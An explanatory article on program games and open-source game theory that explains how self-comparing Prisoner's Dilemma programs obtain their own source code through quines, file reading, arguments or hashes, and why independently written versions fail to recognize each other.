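# How cooperative programs recognize copies of themselves, and why different versions fail to recognize each other

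## The game and the program that cooperates only with copies of itself

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action for its player. The study of such games is called open-source game theory. Its simplest result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than two who cooperate. A program can avoid that outcome with a crude rule: cooperate if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one.

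The rule "cooperate only with copies of yourself" takes one line to state but is harder to implement. The program has to compare its opponent's source code with its own, which includes the code that does the comparing. Two programmers who implement the rule separately will also rarely write the same text, so their programs will usually defect against each other, even though each cooperates with its own copies.

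### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

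If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better in both cases, so player 1 doesn't need to guess what player 2 will do. Game theorists say that D strictly dominates C. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

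Only the order of the four payoffs matters for this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game by T > R > P > S. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (4 in the table), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), and S for cooperating against a defector (0).

Dominance is the strongest argument for defecting, but *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) lists two more. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may bring 0.

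Howard traces a counterargument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966. If both players are fully rational and in the same situation, the reasoning that leads one to a choice should lead the other to the same choice, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. The players must then either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. Whether this argument is sound depends on difficult questions about free will and backwards causation, which Howard chose not to discuss. Howard's paper replaces the people with programs. It is hard to say what makes two people similar enough for the argument to work, but two programs can have the same text.

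### The program game

Player 1 submits a program p and player 2 submits a program q. The computer runs p on the text of q to get player 1's action, written p(q), and runs q on the text of p to get player 2's action, q(p). The players then receive the payoffs that the table assigns to those two actions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write this set-up in Python, where each program is a function that takes the opponent's source code as a string. Two of the simplest programs ignore that string. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D.

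Every program has to produce an action, or the payoffs would be undefined. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, ensures this by using a programming language without loops. Howard limits the running time or the number of steps, and Oesterheld allows a default action, such as D, for a program that never stops. The choice makes little difference to a program that only compares two texts, because comparing two finite strings always finishes.

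The program game is a game whose strategies are programs, so it has its own Nash equilibria, which Tennenholtz calls program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

The dominance argument does not carry over to the program game. Player 1's comparison of 4 with 3 above held player 2's *action* fixed, but here only player 2's *program* is fixed. That program reads player 1's text, so changing the text can change player 2's action. DefectBot is still the best reply to any program that ignores its input, but it may be a poor reply to a program that uses its input.

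A program could use its input to simulate the opponent, running the opponent's program on its own text and choosing its reply based on the output. Howard points out that if both programs do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. The rule that cooperates only with copies avoids this regress because it never runs the opponent's program.

### The exact-copy program and its equilibrium

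In pseudocode the rule looks like this:

```
def exact_copy(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == MY_TEXT:
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

`MY_TEXT` stands for the program's self-text, the text it uses as its own source when comparing itself with an opponent. This section assumes that the self-text is correct; a program can construct it without reading its own file. A program *accepts*, or *recognizes*, an opponent when it cooperates after reading the opponent's text, and *rejects* the opponent when it defects. A self-comparing program cooperates if and only if the opponent's text matches its own under some test. The exact-copy program is the strictest of these because it requires the texts to match character for character.

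*loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a short proof that two copies of the exact-copy program, here called A, form an equilibrium. The proof goes through everything that a deviating player can achieve.

If both players submit A, each program finds that the texts are equal. Both cooperate, and each player gets 3.

If player 1 keeps A and player 2 submits a different text B, then A(B) = D, because A cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Player 2 then gets 0 if B(A) = C and 1 if B(A) = D. Both are less than the 3 that player 2 gets by submitting A, so player 2 loses by deviating, and by symmetry so does player 1. The pair (A, A) is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, and it produces mutual cooperation.

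Any program B whose text differs from A's gets at most 1 against A, even if B is much longer or searches much further ahead. To get 4, B would have to defect while A cooperates, but A cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This makes A unexploitable, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. In the general notation of Duclaux and colleagues, the deviator gets at most the larger of S and P, which is P, and P is less than R. The equilibrium does not depend on T, the reward for betraying a cooperator, so it would still hold if T were raised from 4 to 1,000.

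It is not the only equilibrium, though. Two players who both submit DefectBot are also in equilibrium, since neither can get more than 1 against it. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows both equilibria by adding the self-recognizing program to the original table as a third strategy:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
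| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Exact copy** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The last two rows show that the exact-copy program does as well as DefectBot against the first two opponents and better against a copy of itself. If these were the only three programs in the world, a player would have no reason to submit DefectBot. In the full program game, however, somebody could write a program that cooperates only with the exact text of DefectBot. Against that program, DefectBot would get 4 and the exact-copy program would get 1. Howard therefore allows that there may be no program that is best against every population of opponents.

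### Who found it

The economist R. Preston McAfee described the program in an unpublished paper of 1984. Howard published it in 1988, adding a note just before the article went to print that McAfee had established the same result independently. Oesterheld credits these two with the discovery and says that Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) presented it again. The program has several names. Howard called its strategy MIRROR. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself, and Oesterheld calls it "Cooperate with Copies".

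In his article, Howard credits the idea of letting players read each other to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested a little earlier studying players who wear their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a single number that encodes a program's entire text. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

Tennenholtz proved a more general theorem for games with any number of players. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player by acting together. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. The programs in the proof resemble the exact-copy program. They compare texts and play the agreed strategies if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, they punish that player.

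### Howard's tournament count

An equilibrium proof shows that when both players have submitted the same program, neither gains by switching to another. It does not show how the program performs among a mix of different programs. To explore this, Howard imagined a tournament with several copies of each program, in which each player meets every other player exactly once. The players are anonymous, so no program can recognize an individual from an earlier meeting. Each program receives only the opponent's program, which identifies the opponent's type.

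Howard's example uses slightly different payoffs from those above: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. Five players use the self-recognizing program and five always defect. Each self-recognizer meets four copies of itself and five defectors, scoring 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points. Each defector meets nine opponents that all defect against it, scoring 9 × 1 = 9.

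If mutual cooperation scored 3 instead of 2, the totals would be 17 to 9. The whole lead comes from the four meetings with copies. A single self-recognizer among nine defectors would score 9, the same as everyone else, so the rule is no disadvantage there and becomes an advantage as soon as a second copy appears. This is also why Nakayama finds that, of the three programs in the table, only the self-recognizing one is evolutionarily stable, which means roughly that a small group of newcomers cannot spread through a population of it. Self-recognizers can spread through a population of defectors, because they do as well as defectors against defectors and better among themselves.

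The count is for an imagined field with two types of player, in which all five self-recognizers have exactly the same text. If five people had each written their own version, no two would have matched, and all ten players would have scored 9.

### Same text and same behavior

Tennenholtz traces the idea behind the program to John von Neumann's early work on computer design. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that the program itself or another program can read and compare with other files. In a program game, when the computer runs A against B, it follows the instructions in A's text and treats B's text as data. When it runs B against A, the roles are reversed. The line `opponent_text == MY_TEXT` compares the two texts as data without running either, so an endless loop in the opponent's text does not make the comparison any harder.

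If the two texts match, the opponent will output the same action as the program, because both run the same instructions on the same input. This holds only if the programs use no other input that differs between the players. In Tennenholtz's general theorem, each program can look up which player it belongs to, so players with identical texts may take different actions. The exact-copy program for the Prisoner's Dilemma does not use this information, so two copies of it always output the same action.

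Two programs can behave identically even if their source code differs. Adding a comment to DefectBot changes its text, but it still defects against everyone. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, says the exact-copy test requires "byte-for-byte identical" source code, and objects that a program using this test refuses to cooperate with an agent that is functionally identical but formatted differently or written in another language.

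In a repeated game, a program can try to recognize its twin by behavior instead of text. Howard mentions an entry by J. Graaskamp in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which tried to do this from the way the opponent played the first 56 moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves to observe, so the text is the only evidence. Nakayama shows that no program can work out from the text how every opponent behaves on every possible input. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes a given function. It is still possible to recognize some programs that behave alike, such as those that differ only in their comments, so a test can be looser than exact equality.

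Two self-comparing programs can follow the same rule and still compute different functions. Suppose A′ follows the same rule as A but has a different layout, and compares what it reads with its own text rather than A's. When given the text of A, A cooperates and A′ defects, because the rule refers to the program's own text and the two texts differ. Even a perfect test for equal behavior, if one existed, would therefore tell them apart.

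The pseudocode therefore leaves the builder with three jobs. The first is to supply `MY_TEXT`, which has to be the text of the finished program, including the comparison. The second is to decide whether `==` requires every character to match or ignores differences that don't matter. The third is to check how the program and other versions treat each other, since the equilibrium proof covers only players who submit the same text.

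## How a program obtains its own source code

A builder cannot supply `MY_TEXT` by pasting the program's full text into the program between quotation marks, because the program would then have to be longer than itself.

### The length obstacle

A program cannot hold its own full text as a quoted string. If the program has n characters, the string alone takes up at least n, and the quotation marks, the name `MY_TEXT` and the comparison take up more, so the program would have to be longer than n characters. Line breaks add further length, since an ordinary quoted string in Python needs two characters, `\n`, for each of them.

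A programmer cannot store a program's complete source code inside it by pasting the text into a string. The program starts with an empty string, `MY_TEXT`. Pasting the whole program between the quotation marks fills the string, but the pasted copy still has an empty `MY_TEXT`, so it no longer matches the program around it. Filling the copy's `MY_TEXT` the same way leaves another empty `MY_TEXT` inside that. Each round also makes the program longer, so the string is still too short.

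Storing a checksum instead causes a similar problem. A checksum is a short number computed from a text, so writing it into the program changes the text and therefore the checksum.

The length argument only rules out *storing* the full text. A program can still store a shorter string and compute its full text from that. (It can then compute its checksum too, if the builder prefers to compare checksums.)

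### A template and its quotation

A quine is a program that produces its own source code without reading it from outside. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter named quines after the logician W. V. O. Quine. *Quine*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the idea with an English sentence: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

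The sentence refers to itself without using a phrase like "this sentence". It describes how to build a sentence by writing a seven-word phrase in quotation marks and then again without them. Following this description produces the original sentence.

A quine does the same with code. *Quine Programs*, a teaching page, gives the classic recipe in two steps: store a string with a placeholder in it, then print the string with the string itself filled in at the placeholder. In Python the program can have two lines, and the second is easy to write first:

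```
template = ???
print(template.format(hole=repr(template)))
```

The function `repr` returns a string as a programmer would type it in source code, with quotation marks around it and `\n` for each line break. The function `format` replaces the placeholder `{hole}` with this quotation.

The next step is to write out the text of the whole program, with `{hole}` in place of the question marks:

```
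template = {hole}
print(template.format(hole=repr(template)))
```

This text is the template. The last step is to quote it and put the quotation where the question marks stood:

```
template = 'template = {hole}\nprint(template.format(hole=repr(template)))'
print(template.format(hole=repr(template)))
```

Arbital gives this quine and credits it to Nate Soares. When the program runs, `format` copies the beginning of the template, `template = `, then inserts the quoted template at the placeholder, which produces the program's first line. It then copies the rest of the template, which produces the second line.

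The template has 61 characters. Its quotation has 64, because it adds two quotation marks and writes the line break as two characters. Replacing the 6 characters of `{hole}` with those 64 gives 61 − 6 + 64 = 119 characters, the length of the two-line program without its final line break. The template is about half as long as the program. It doesn't need to contain a filled-in copy of itself, because the program fills `{hole}` only when it runs.

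### From a quine to a self-comparing program

Printing is only one thing to do with the text. Arbital notes that the same trick works for any operation that a program can perform on a string, so the builder can replace the printing with a comparison. The change has to go into the code and into the template:

```
def exact_copy(opponent_text):
    template = 'def exact_copy(opponent_text):\n    template = {hole}\n    my_text = template.format(hole=repr(template))\n    return "C" if opponent_text == my_text else "D"\n'
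    my_text = template.format(hole=repr(template))
    return "C" if opponent_text == my_text else "D"
```

The variable `my_text` holds the self-text, which the program rebuilds each time it runs. The program returns C if it is given its own source code and D otherwise. The `\n` at the end of the template stands for the line break at the end of the file. If the file had no final line break, or two, the self-text would differ from it by one character and the program would return D for its own copies.

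Much shorter versions exist. *A self-recognizing function*, a blog post, does it in one line of Python:

```
lambda x, s = 'lambda x, s = %r : s%%s == x' : s%s == x
```

Here `%r` is the placeholder for the quotation, `%%` stands for a single percent sign, and `s%s` fills the string into itself. According to the post, the function recognizes its source only up to equivalent ways of writing a string in Python, such as `'a'` and `'''a'''`. If someone types the stored string with triple quotation marks, Python stores the same string, but `%r` still writes it with single ones. The text the function computes would then differ from its actual source, and it would return False.

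Each part of the logic now stands in the program twice, and a builder who edits the code but forgets the template leaves the program with a stale self-text. A small build script avoids this. The builder keeps only the template, in a separate file, and the script produces the program from it:

```
template = open("exact_copy.template").read()
program = template.format(hole=repr(template))
open("exact_copy.py", "w").write(program)
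```

The script also keeps the quotation marks consistent, because `repr` both writes the string into the program and quotes it again when the program runs. Because `format` treats every pair of braces as a placeholder, any other braces in the program need to be doubled in the template.

Programmers have discovered self-recognizing programs several times. *Narcissist*, an article on Esolang, a wiki about experimental programming languages, calls such a program a narcissist and describes it as the yes-or-no version of a quine. It credits Chris Pressey with the idea in 2007 and Jasvir Nagra with a nearly identical one in 2005. It leaves open whether the idea is older, but Howard's article already contained two such algorithms in 1988.

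### Howard's two algorithms

To show that a program can recognize itself, Howard wrote one that does, first in plain English and then in BASIC. Each version stores half of its own text and checks the opponent's text against that half twice, without ever assembling its full text.

The English algorithm consists of four sentences of instructions, followed by the same four sentences in quotation marks. If T stands for the instructions, the whole algorithm is T "T". A person who follows it, with somebody's proposed algorithm in hand, proceeds like this:

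1. Check that the first part of the proposed algorithm is the text that stands in quotation marks at the end of the instructions. That text is T.
2. Check that the remainder is a copy of the first part, in quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, declare that it is the same algorithm. Otherwise declare that it is a different one.

The only text that passes both checks is T "T", the algorithm itself. The fourth sentence of the instructions only introduces the quoted text.

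The second check is needed because an algorithm could have the same instructions followed by different quoted text. That algorithm would pass the first check but behave differently, because anyone following it would look for the other text. For the same reason, Howard counts any data that a program stores as part of the program.

The BASIC program has 37 lines, numbered in tens. Lines 10 to 180 are the working code. Lines 190 to 360 are DATA statements, which hold text for a program to read, and each repeats one line of the working code. For example, line 10 is `linenum = 0` and line 190 is `DATA linenum = 0`. Line 370 is `END`.

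One loop checks both halves. In Python-like pseudocode it works as follows:

```
linenum = 0
for part in (1, 2):
    insert = " " if part == 1 else " DATA "
    for stored_line in DATA:
        linenum = linenum + 10
        expected = str(linenum) + insert + stored_line
        if next_opponent_line() != expected:
            stop with "Different Program"
check that the last line is "370 END"
print "Same Program"
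```

In the first pass, the program puts a line number and a space in front of each stored line, which gives lines 10 to 180. It then starts again from the first stored line, now inserting the word DATA after the line number, which gives lines 190 to 360. The program thus checks 36 lines of its opponent with 18 stored lines, and it checks the last line separately. Each pass ends at the stored line that consists only of the word STOP, which is also the last instruction of the code.

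For use in the game, "Same Program" would become C and "Different Program" would become D.

Howard notes that the program relies on BASIC to drop the blanks in front of a DATA string and on the function `STR$` to return only a number's digits. In dialects where `STR$` puts a space before a positive number, the program would expect every line to begin with a space and would reject its own text at line 10.

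### The recursion theorem

Howard's constructions show that one rule is possible in two languages, but the recursion theorem covers every computable rule in any general-purpose language. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states the theorem for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and credits Stephen Kleene with first proving it, in a different form, in the 1930s.

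In the notation of the program game, the theorem reads:

**Recursion theorem.** For every computable function f(e, x) there is a program e such that e(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

On the left, the computer runs e. On the right, f receives e as text, along with x. The builder can therefore write f as if its first input will be the program's own text, and the theorem guarantees a program e that needs only x and gives the same result. If f never finishes when given e and x, e never finishes on x either.

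The proof uses an earlier result, the s-m-n theorem, whose odd name comes from Kleene's notation. It concerns programs with two inputs and the possibility of fixing one of them in advance. A program that adds two numbers, for instance, becomes a program that adds 3 to any number if a programmer writes the 3 into it. The theorem says that a computer can do this rewriting:

**s-m-n theorem.** There is a computable function s such that, for every program v with two inputs and every text u, s(v, u) is the text of a program with one input, and s(v, u)(x) = v(u, x) for every x.

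In Python, s could start v's code with a line containing `u = ` followed by the quotation of u. Because s only edits text and never runs v, it always finishes.

Now take any computable function f(e, x). Let v be a program that does the following on inputs u and x: compute the text s(u, u), then compute f(s(u, u), x). Such a program exists because both s and f are computable. Let e = s(v, v), which is the program v with its own text fixed as its first input. For every x:

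```
e(x) = s(v, v)(x)        because e is s(v, v)
     = v(v, x)           by the s-m-n theorem
     = f(s(v, v), x)     by the definition of v
     = f(e, x)           because e is s(v, v)
```

This completes the proof. The choice of v can look like a trick, but the Python program and Howard's English algorithm already contain each of its parts:

| In the proof | In the Python program | In Howard's English algorithm |
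|---|---|---|
| v, the code that expects a text u | the template with an empty `{hole}` | the instructions T |
| s(u, u), a text combined with its own quotation | `template.format(hole=repr(template))` | a text followed by the same text in quotation marks |
| e = s(v, v), the finished program | the template with its own quotation filled in | T "T" |

Such a machine begins by computing its own description, as `exact_copy` does in the line that computes `my_text`. Fenner points out that it is convenient to pretend that the description is already on the machine's tape, the strip from which a Turing machine reads its input. Fenner also proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which an algorithm turns any given procedure f into the matching program e. The build script above is a small algorithm of this kind.

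The theorem provides the program's text but no information about what the program will do. One of Fenner's exercises describes a machine that, on any input, only runs itself on that input. The theorem guarantees that this machine exists, but it runs forever even though it has its full description. Another machine is built to run itself on the empty input and then give the opposite answer, but it never gives an answer. A self-comparing program avoids this problem because it never runs the text.

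### A program for every decidable rule

Nakayama applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let K(x, y) be any relation between two programs that is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and answers correctly whether K holds. Nakayama's first lemma states that there is then a program x that cooperates with y exactly when K(x, y) holds:

x(y) = C if K(x, y) holds, and x(y) = D otherwise.

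To prove this, let h(x, y) be C if K(x, y) holds and D otherwise. The function h is computable because K is decidable, so the recursion theorem gives a program x with x(y) = h(x, y) for every y. Since h always has a value, x always produces an action, as the program game requires.

The exact-copy program is the special case in which K(x, y) means "y is the same text as x". An algorithm can decide whether two texts are equal, so the program exists. The lemma also allows looser rules, such as "y is the same text as x apart from comments". It doesn't apply to "y behaves like x on every input", which is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

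A program that the lemma shows to exist may still be a bad one to submit. For example, the relation "y is at least as long as x" is also decidable, so there is a program that cooperates with every opponent at least as long as itself. A DefectBot with enough comments added would exploit it. Nakayama notes that cooperation under the lemma may not be mutual, and that y may not be a player of the game, since a program can satisfy K without ever returning C or D. To get mutual cooperation, a builder has to choose K more carefully.

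According to Nakayama's appendix, infinitely many programs e satisfy the lemma's equation whenever f always has a value, as h does. If v′ is v with a comment added and e′ = s(v′, v′), the same proof shows that e′(x) = f(e′, x) for every x. The programs e and e′ follow the same rule but have different texts, and longer comments give any number of others.

If K is equality, these programs all reject each other, as A and A′ did. Howard describes such a variant of the BASIC program, made by adding the same extra spaces to one line and its matching DATA statement.

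### Three ways to supply the self-text

A program can get its own source code by quining, by reading the file that contains it, or by receiving the text as an argument from whoever runs the game. All three methods can produce an exact-copy program.

**Quining** uses nothing outside the program, so it works even when the rules forbid access to files, and it produces the same self-text wherever the program runs. The computed text must match the submitted text exactly, and mismatches usually come from quoting. *Here's a good puzzle*, an entry in the C FAQ, says that a truly portable quine is quite difficult to write because of quoting and character sets. Its classic example assumes that the double quotation mark has the character code 34, which is true in ASCII but not in every character set.

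The same example must be written on one line. According to the C FAQ, if someone splits it over two, its first run will print the correct one-line version. A self-comparing program with this flaw isn't corrected this way, because it prints only C or D. Its builder never sees the faulty self-text, and the program defects against its own copies without any error message.

The text can also change after the builder submits it. If whoever runs the game strips blank lines or adds a header before showing each program to its opponent, the opponent's text no longer matches the program's copy of its own source, even when both players submitted the same file.

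**Reading the file** is the easiest method to write. Esolang gives a one-line Python version that compares its input with `open(__file__).read()`, where `__file__` holds the location of the running program, and labels the quining version "non-cheating". *Quine Programs* says that a quine, as a puzzle, may not "step outside itself". In a program game, reading the file works as long as the file is there and contains the right text. The program's copy of its own text also reflects every edit without needing a template.

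Even the one-line version can fail because of a trailing line break. Python's `input()` drops the line break at the end of what it reads, while `read()` keeps the one at the end of the file. If the builder's editor ends the file with a line break, as many editors do, the program rejects its own text.

A more serious difficulty is that the runner may not start the program from the program's own file. Many runners load the submitted text as a string and execute it. Depending on how they do this, `__file__` is either undefined or contains the path of the runner's script. In the second case, the program compares its opponent's source code with the runner's instead of its own. One Scheme tournament banned programs from reading or writing files, and its organizer planned to add code to each submission before running it. A program that managed to read its file anyway would have read a different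 text from the one its builder wrote.

File reading can also make simulations inaccurate. Suppose program p reads its file to get its own text, and an opponent q runs p's code inside q's process to predict p's action. If `__file__` then refers to q's file, p's code compares q's text with itself and returns C. In the real game, p compares its own text with q's and returns D. The prediction fails because p's action depends partly on where p runs, while the notation p(q) implies that it depends only on the two texts.

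A program can **receive its source code as an argument** from the runner instead of producing the text itself. In a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on the prediction-market site Manifold, each entry is a JavaScript function that receives the opponent's source code as its first argument and its own as its second. The exact-copy rule then takes a single comparison of the two. This saves space, which matters because entries are limited to 300 characters. A quine has to include most of its code twice, which would leave fewer than 150 characters for the logic.

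The builder has to trust the runner to pass the right text and to treat both texts alike. If the runner added a header to the opponent's text but not to the program's own, no program would accept a copy of itself. But this route leaves the builder no template to maintain or quoting to get right, and the program's copy of its own source is never out of date.

### Why receiving the text differs from quining

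It is tempting to regard the argument as a mere convenience that saves the builder from writing a quine. Players preparing for the Scheme tournament asked for it on those grounds. Others objected that the change would alter the game, and the organizer kept the original rule. In their discussion a player brought up a program that receives its own text and a second program wrapped around it. In Python the pair looks like this:

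```
def clique(self_text, opponent_text):
    return "C" if opponent_text == self_text else "D"

def wrapped(self_text, opponent_text):
    return clique(CLIQUE_TEXT, opponent_text)
```

`CLIQUE_TEXT` is the source code of `clique`. The wrapped program can contain it as an ordinary quoted string because `clique` is a different, shorter program. `wrapped` ignores the `self_text` that the runner passes and returns what `clique` would return if given `CLIQUE_TEXT` instead. It therefore accepts `clique` and rejects copies of itself.

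Like `wrapped`, a quining program contains its own self-text, which nobody can change from outside. Calling a program twice with the same opponent text Y shows whether it behaves like `clique` or `wrapped`. If the caller passes Y as the self-text the first time and a different text Z the second time, `clique` returns C and then D, while `wrapped` returns the same action both times.

The difference matters when somebody rewrites a program without changing what it computes. A player could, for example, encrypt the whole program and add a short routine that decrypts and runs it. If the player encrypts the quining program `exact_copy` this way, the result still accepts only the text of the original `exact_copy`, so it rejects its own copies. An encrypted `clique` still returns C exactly when its two arguments match, but the runner now passes the new text as the first argument, so the program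 accepts copies of itself and rejects the old `clique`.

The recursion theorem explains the difference between `clique` and `exact_copy`. `clique` is the function f(e, x), whose first input has not yet been filled in. `exact_copy` is the program e, in which the theorem has already filled in that input with the program's own text. A rewritten e therefore still contains the old text, while a rewritten f can take whatever text it is given next.

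Anyone who runs a program that takes its own source code as an input can pass it a different text, though, including an opponent that simulates it. An opponent with the text Y can call `clique(Y, Y)` and get C, although `clique` will defect against it in the real game. To predict correctly, the opponent has to pass the text of `clique` as the first argument. A quining program has no such argument, so a faithful simulation always returns the action that the program will take.

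The best method usually depends on the rules of the game. If the runner passes each program its own text, using that text is simpler and less error-prone than writing a quine. Otherwise, the safest option is a quine that a build script generates from a single template. Reading the source file is reasonable only when the builder also controls the software that runs the game.

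## Why a comparison that includes the checker is circular

However a program gets its own text, that text includes the code that does the comparing. This makes the comparison circular in three ways. A program that stores a hash of its own text needs a hash that matches a text containing that same hash. Two programs that each run the other to find out what it will do never finish. And when two programs both compare texts, whether they behave alike depends on the result of the comparison.

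A builder can avoid the hash problem and the endless simulation, but the programs' behavior will still depend on the comparison's answer. This is harmless in operation because the comparison still finishes with a definite answer. However, it means that the answer can't be a discovery about the two programs.

### A program that stores its own hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed number of bits, and changing a single character of the text gives an unrelated result. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Storing 64 digits looks much cheaper than storing a template half as long as the program:

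```
MY_HASH = "..."      # 64 hexadecimal digits

def hash_copy(opponent_text):
    return "C" if sha256(opponent_text) == MY_HASH else "D"
```

Let P(h) be the text of this program with the digits h between the quotation marks, and let H be the hash function. The program accepts its own copies only if h = H(P(h)). Mathematicians call such an h a fixed point because hashing the text that contains it returns h.

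Leichter (2022), in *Solving Matt's hash problem*, points out that filling the field with zeros, hashing the text and writing the result into the field changes the hash, and that every repetition changes it again. In the same mailing-list thread, Dukhovni (2022) treats the step from h to H(P(h)) as a random function to estimate the chance of finding a fixed point, a value of h that this step leaves unchanged. A given text has no fixed point with a probability of about 37% (1/e). The builder can then change a comment and try again, but even when a fixed point exists, it is hard to find. Each candidate works with probability 1/2ⁿ for an n-bit hash, so the search takes about 2ⁿ trials.

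This is feasible for short hashes. Marks's *Fixed-Point Hash Finder* describes a program that found this sentence by trial and error: "The SHA-256 hash of this sentence begins with b43c8b9." Seven hexadecimal digits are 28 bits, so the search takes about 268 million trials, and each further digit makes it 16 times as long. All 64 digits would take about 10⁷⁷ trials, or more than 10⁵⁷ years at a trillion trials per second.

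Storing only the first seven digits doesn't help, because any hash short enough for the builder to find a fixed point by trial is also short enough for an opponent to forge. An opponent could vary a comment in DefectBot until its hash began with the same seven digits, which would take about 268 million trials, the same number the builder needs.

A broken hash function offers a shortcut, with the same drawback. For MD5, an older 128-bit function, researchers can construct two different blocks of data, a and b, that can be swapped at a chosen place in a file without changing its hash. Kopf's *Postscript that shows its own MD5* uses this to make a document that displays its own hash. The file contains 128 comparisons of the form `a == b`, each with its own pair of blocks. Replacing a with b makes the comparison true instead of false, so each comparison stores a bit that Kopf can set without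 affecting the hash. Kopf computes the file's hash and then sets the 128 bits to match it.

In a program game, this trick would let an opponent exploit the program. The opponent could copy it and swap one block, which changes one bit of the stored hash but not the actual hash. The original would accept the altered copy because its hash is correct, but the copy would reject the original because it now checks for a different hash. The copy would get 4 and the original 0.

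### Leaving the hash out, or computing it later

The same equation arises in software tools that name files by their hashes. Nix, a tool for installing software, can store a package under a path that contains a hash of the package's contents, and those contents often include the path itself. Nix's *Content-Addressing Store Objects* calls finding the fixed point computationally infeasible, so Nix replaces the package's own path with a fixed marker before hashing.

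Hufschmitt (2020), in *Self-references in a content-addressed Nix*, describes how Nix hashes a package that contains its own path. Nix builds the package under a temporary path of the same length as the final one, replaces every mention of the temporary path with a marker, computes the hash, and then replaces each marker with the final path. This fails if a text search can't find a mention, for example inside a compressed file, but Hufschmitt reports that it works remarkably well in practice.

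A self-comparing program can do the same with its hash:

```
def masked_copy(opponent_text):
    masked = opponent_text.replace(MY_HASH, "0" * 64)
    return "C" if sha256(masked) == MY_HASH else "D"
```

The builder fills the field with 64 zeros, hashes that text and writes the result into the field. The program now accepts its own copies, but it also accepts the earlier version with the zeros. That version contains no `MY_HASH` to replace, so it hashes to `MY_HASH`. When it runs, it compares every opponent's hash with 64 zeros, so in practice it always defects. Anyone who submits it against `masked_copy` gets 4.

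To prevent this, the program should also return D unless the opponent's text contains `MY_HASH` exactly once. The hash then verifies everything outside the field, and the extra line verifies the field itself. Howard's English algorithm has the same two checks, one for the instructions and one for the stored copy.

The same kind of gap has caused a security problem in Windows. A Windows program can carry a digital signature based on a hash that leaves out certain fields, including the one that holds the signature. Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) reports that some installers kept a download address in this unhashed area so that their developer could sign once and produce different installers. Attackers changed the address, and the installers downloaded a different program while their signatures remained valid. Any data that affects what a program does must be either hashed or checked separately.

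The circularity can also involve two programs. Howard mentions that a modified algorithm would give a pair, P and Q, that accept each other although neither accepts its own copies. If P stored Q's hash and Q stored P's, the builder could not compute either hash first. The programming language Unison identifies each definition by its hash, so it faces the same problem when definitions refer to each other. It gives the whole group one hash and identifies each member by its position in the group. It determines the positions by sorting the members by hashes that it computes with the cycle removed.

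The other solution is for a quining program to compute its hash when it runs, so that the hash never has to appear in the source. Diels-Grabsch used this method for a C program that prints its own SHA-512 hash. The method is acceptable for a self-comparing program, although Kopf, who considered it for the document, felt that it was cheating. It is rarely useful, though, because a program that has rebuilt its full text can compare that text directly.

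Diels-Grabsch's program also avoids storing a copy of most of its code. SHA-512 processes a text from left to right in blocks of 128 bytes, keeping a short internal state. The code before the program's last string is exactly ten blocks long. A script computed the state after those ten blocks and put it into the last string, and the program continues the calculation from there. Inserting the state doesn't change its value, because it depends only on the code before that string.

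### Programs that run each other

Howard remarks that simulating the opponent looks at first like an easy way to do well. In pseudocode, a simple version copies whatever action it forecasts:

```
def copy_forecast(opponent_text):
    return run(opponent_text, my_text)
```

Here `run` runs the opponent's program on this program's text. If p and q both do this, computing p(q) requires the result of q(p), which requires the result of p(q), so neither returns an action. Better quining would not help, because each program already has a correct copy of its own text.

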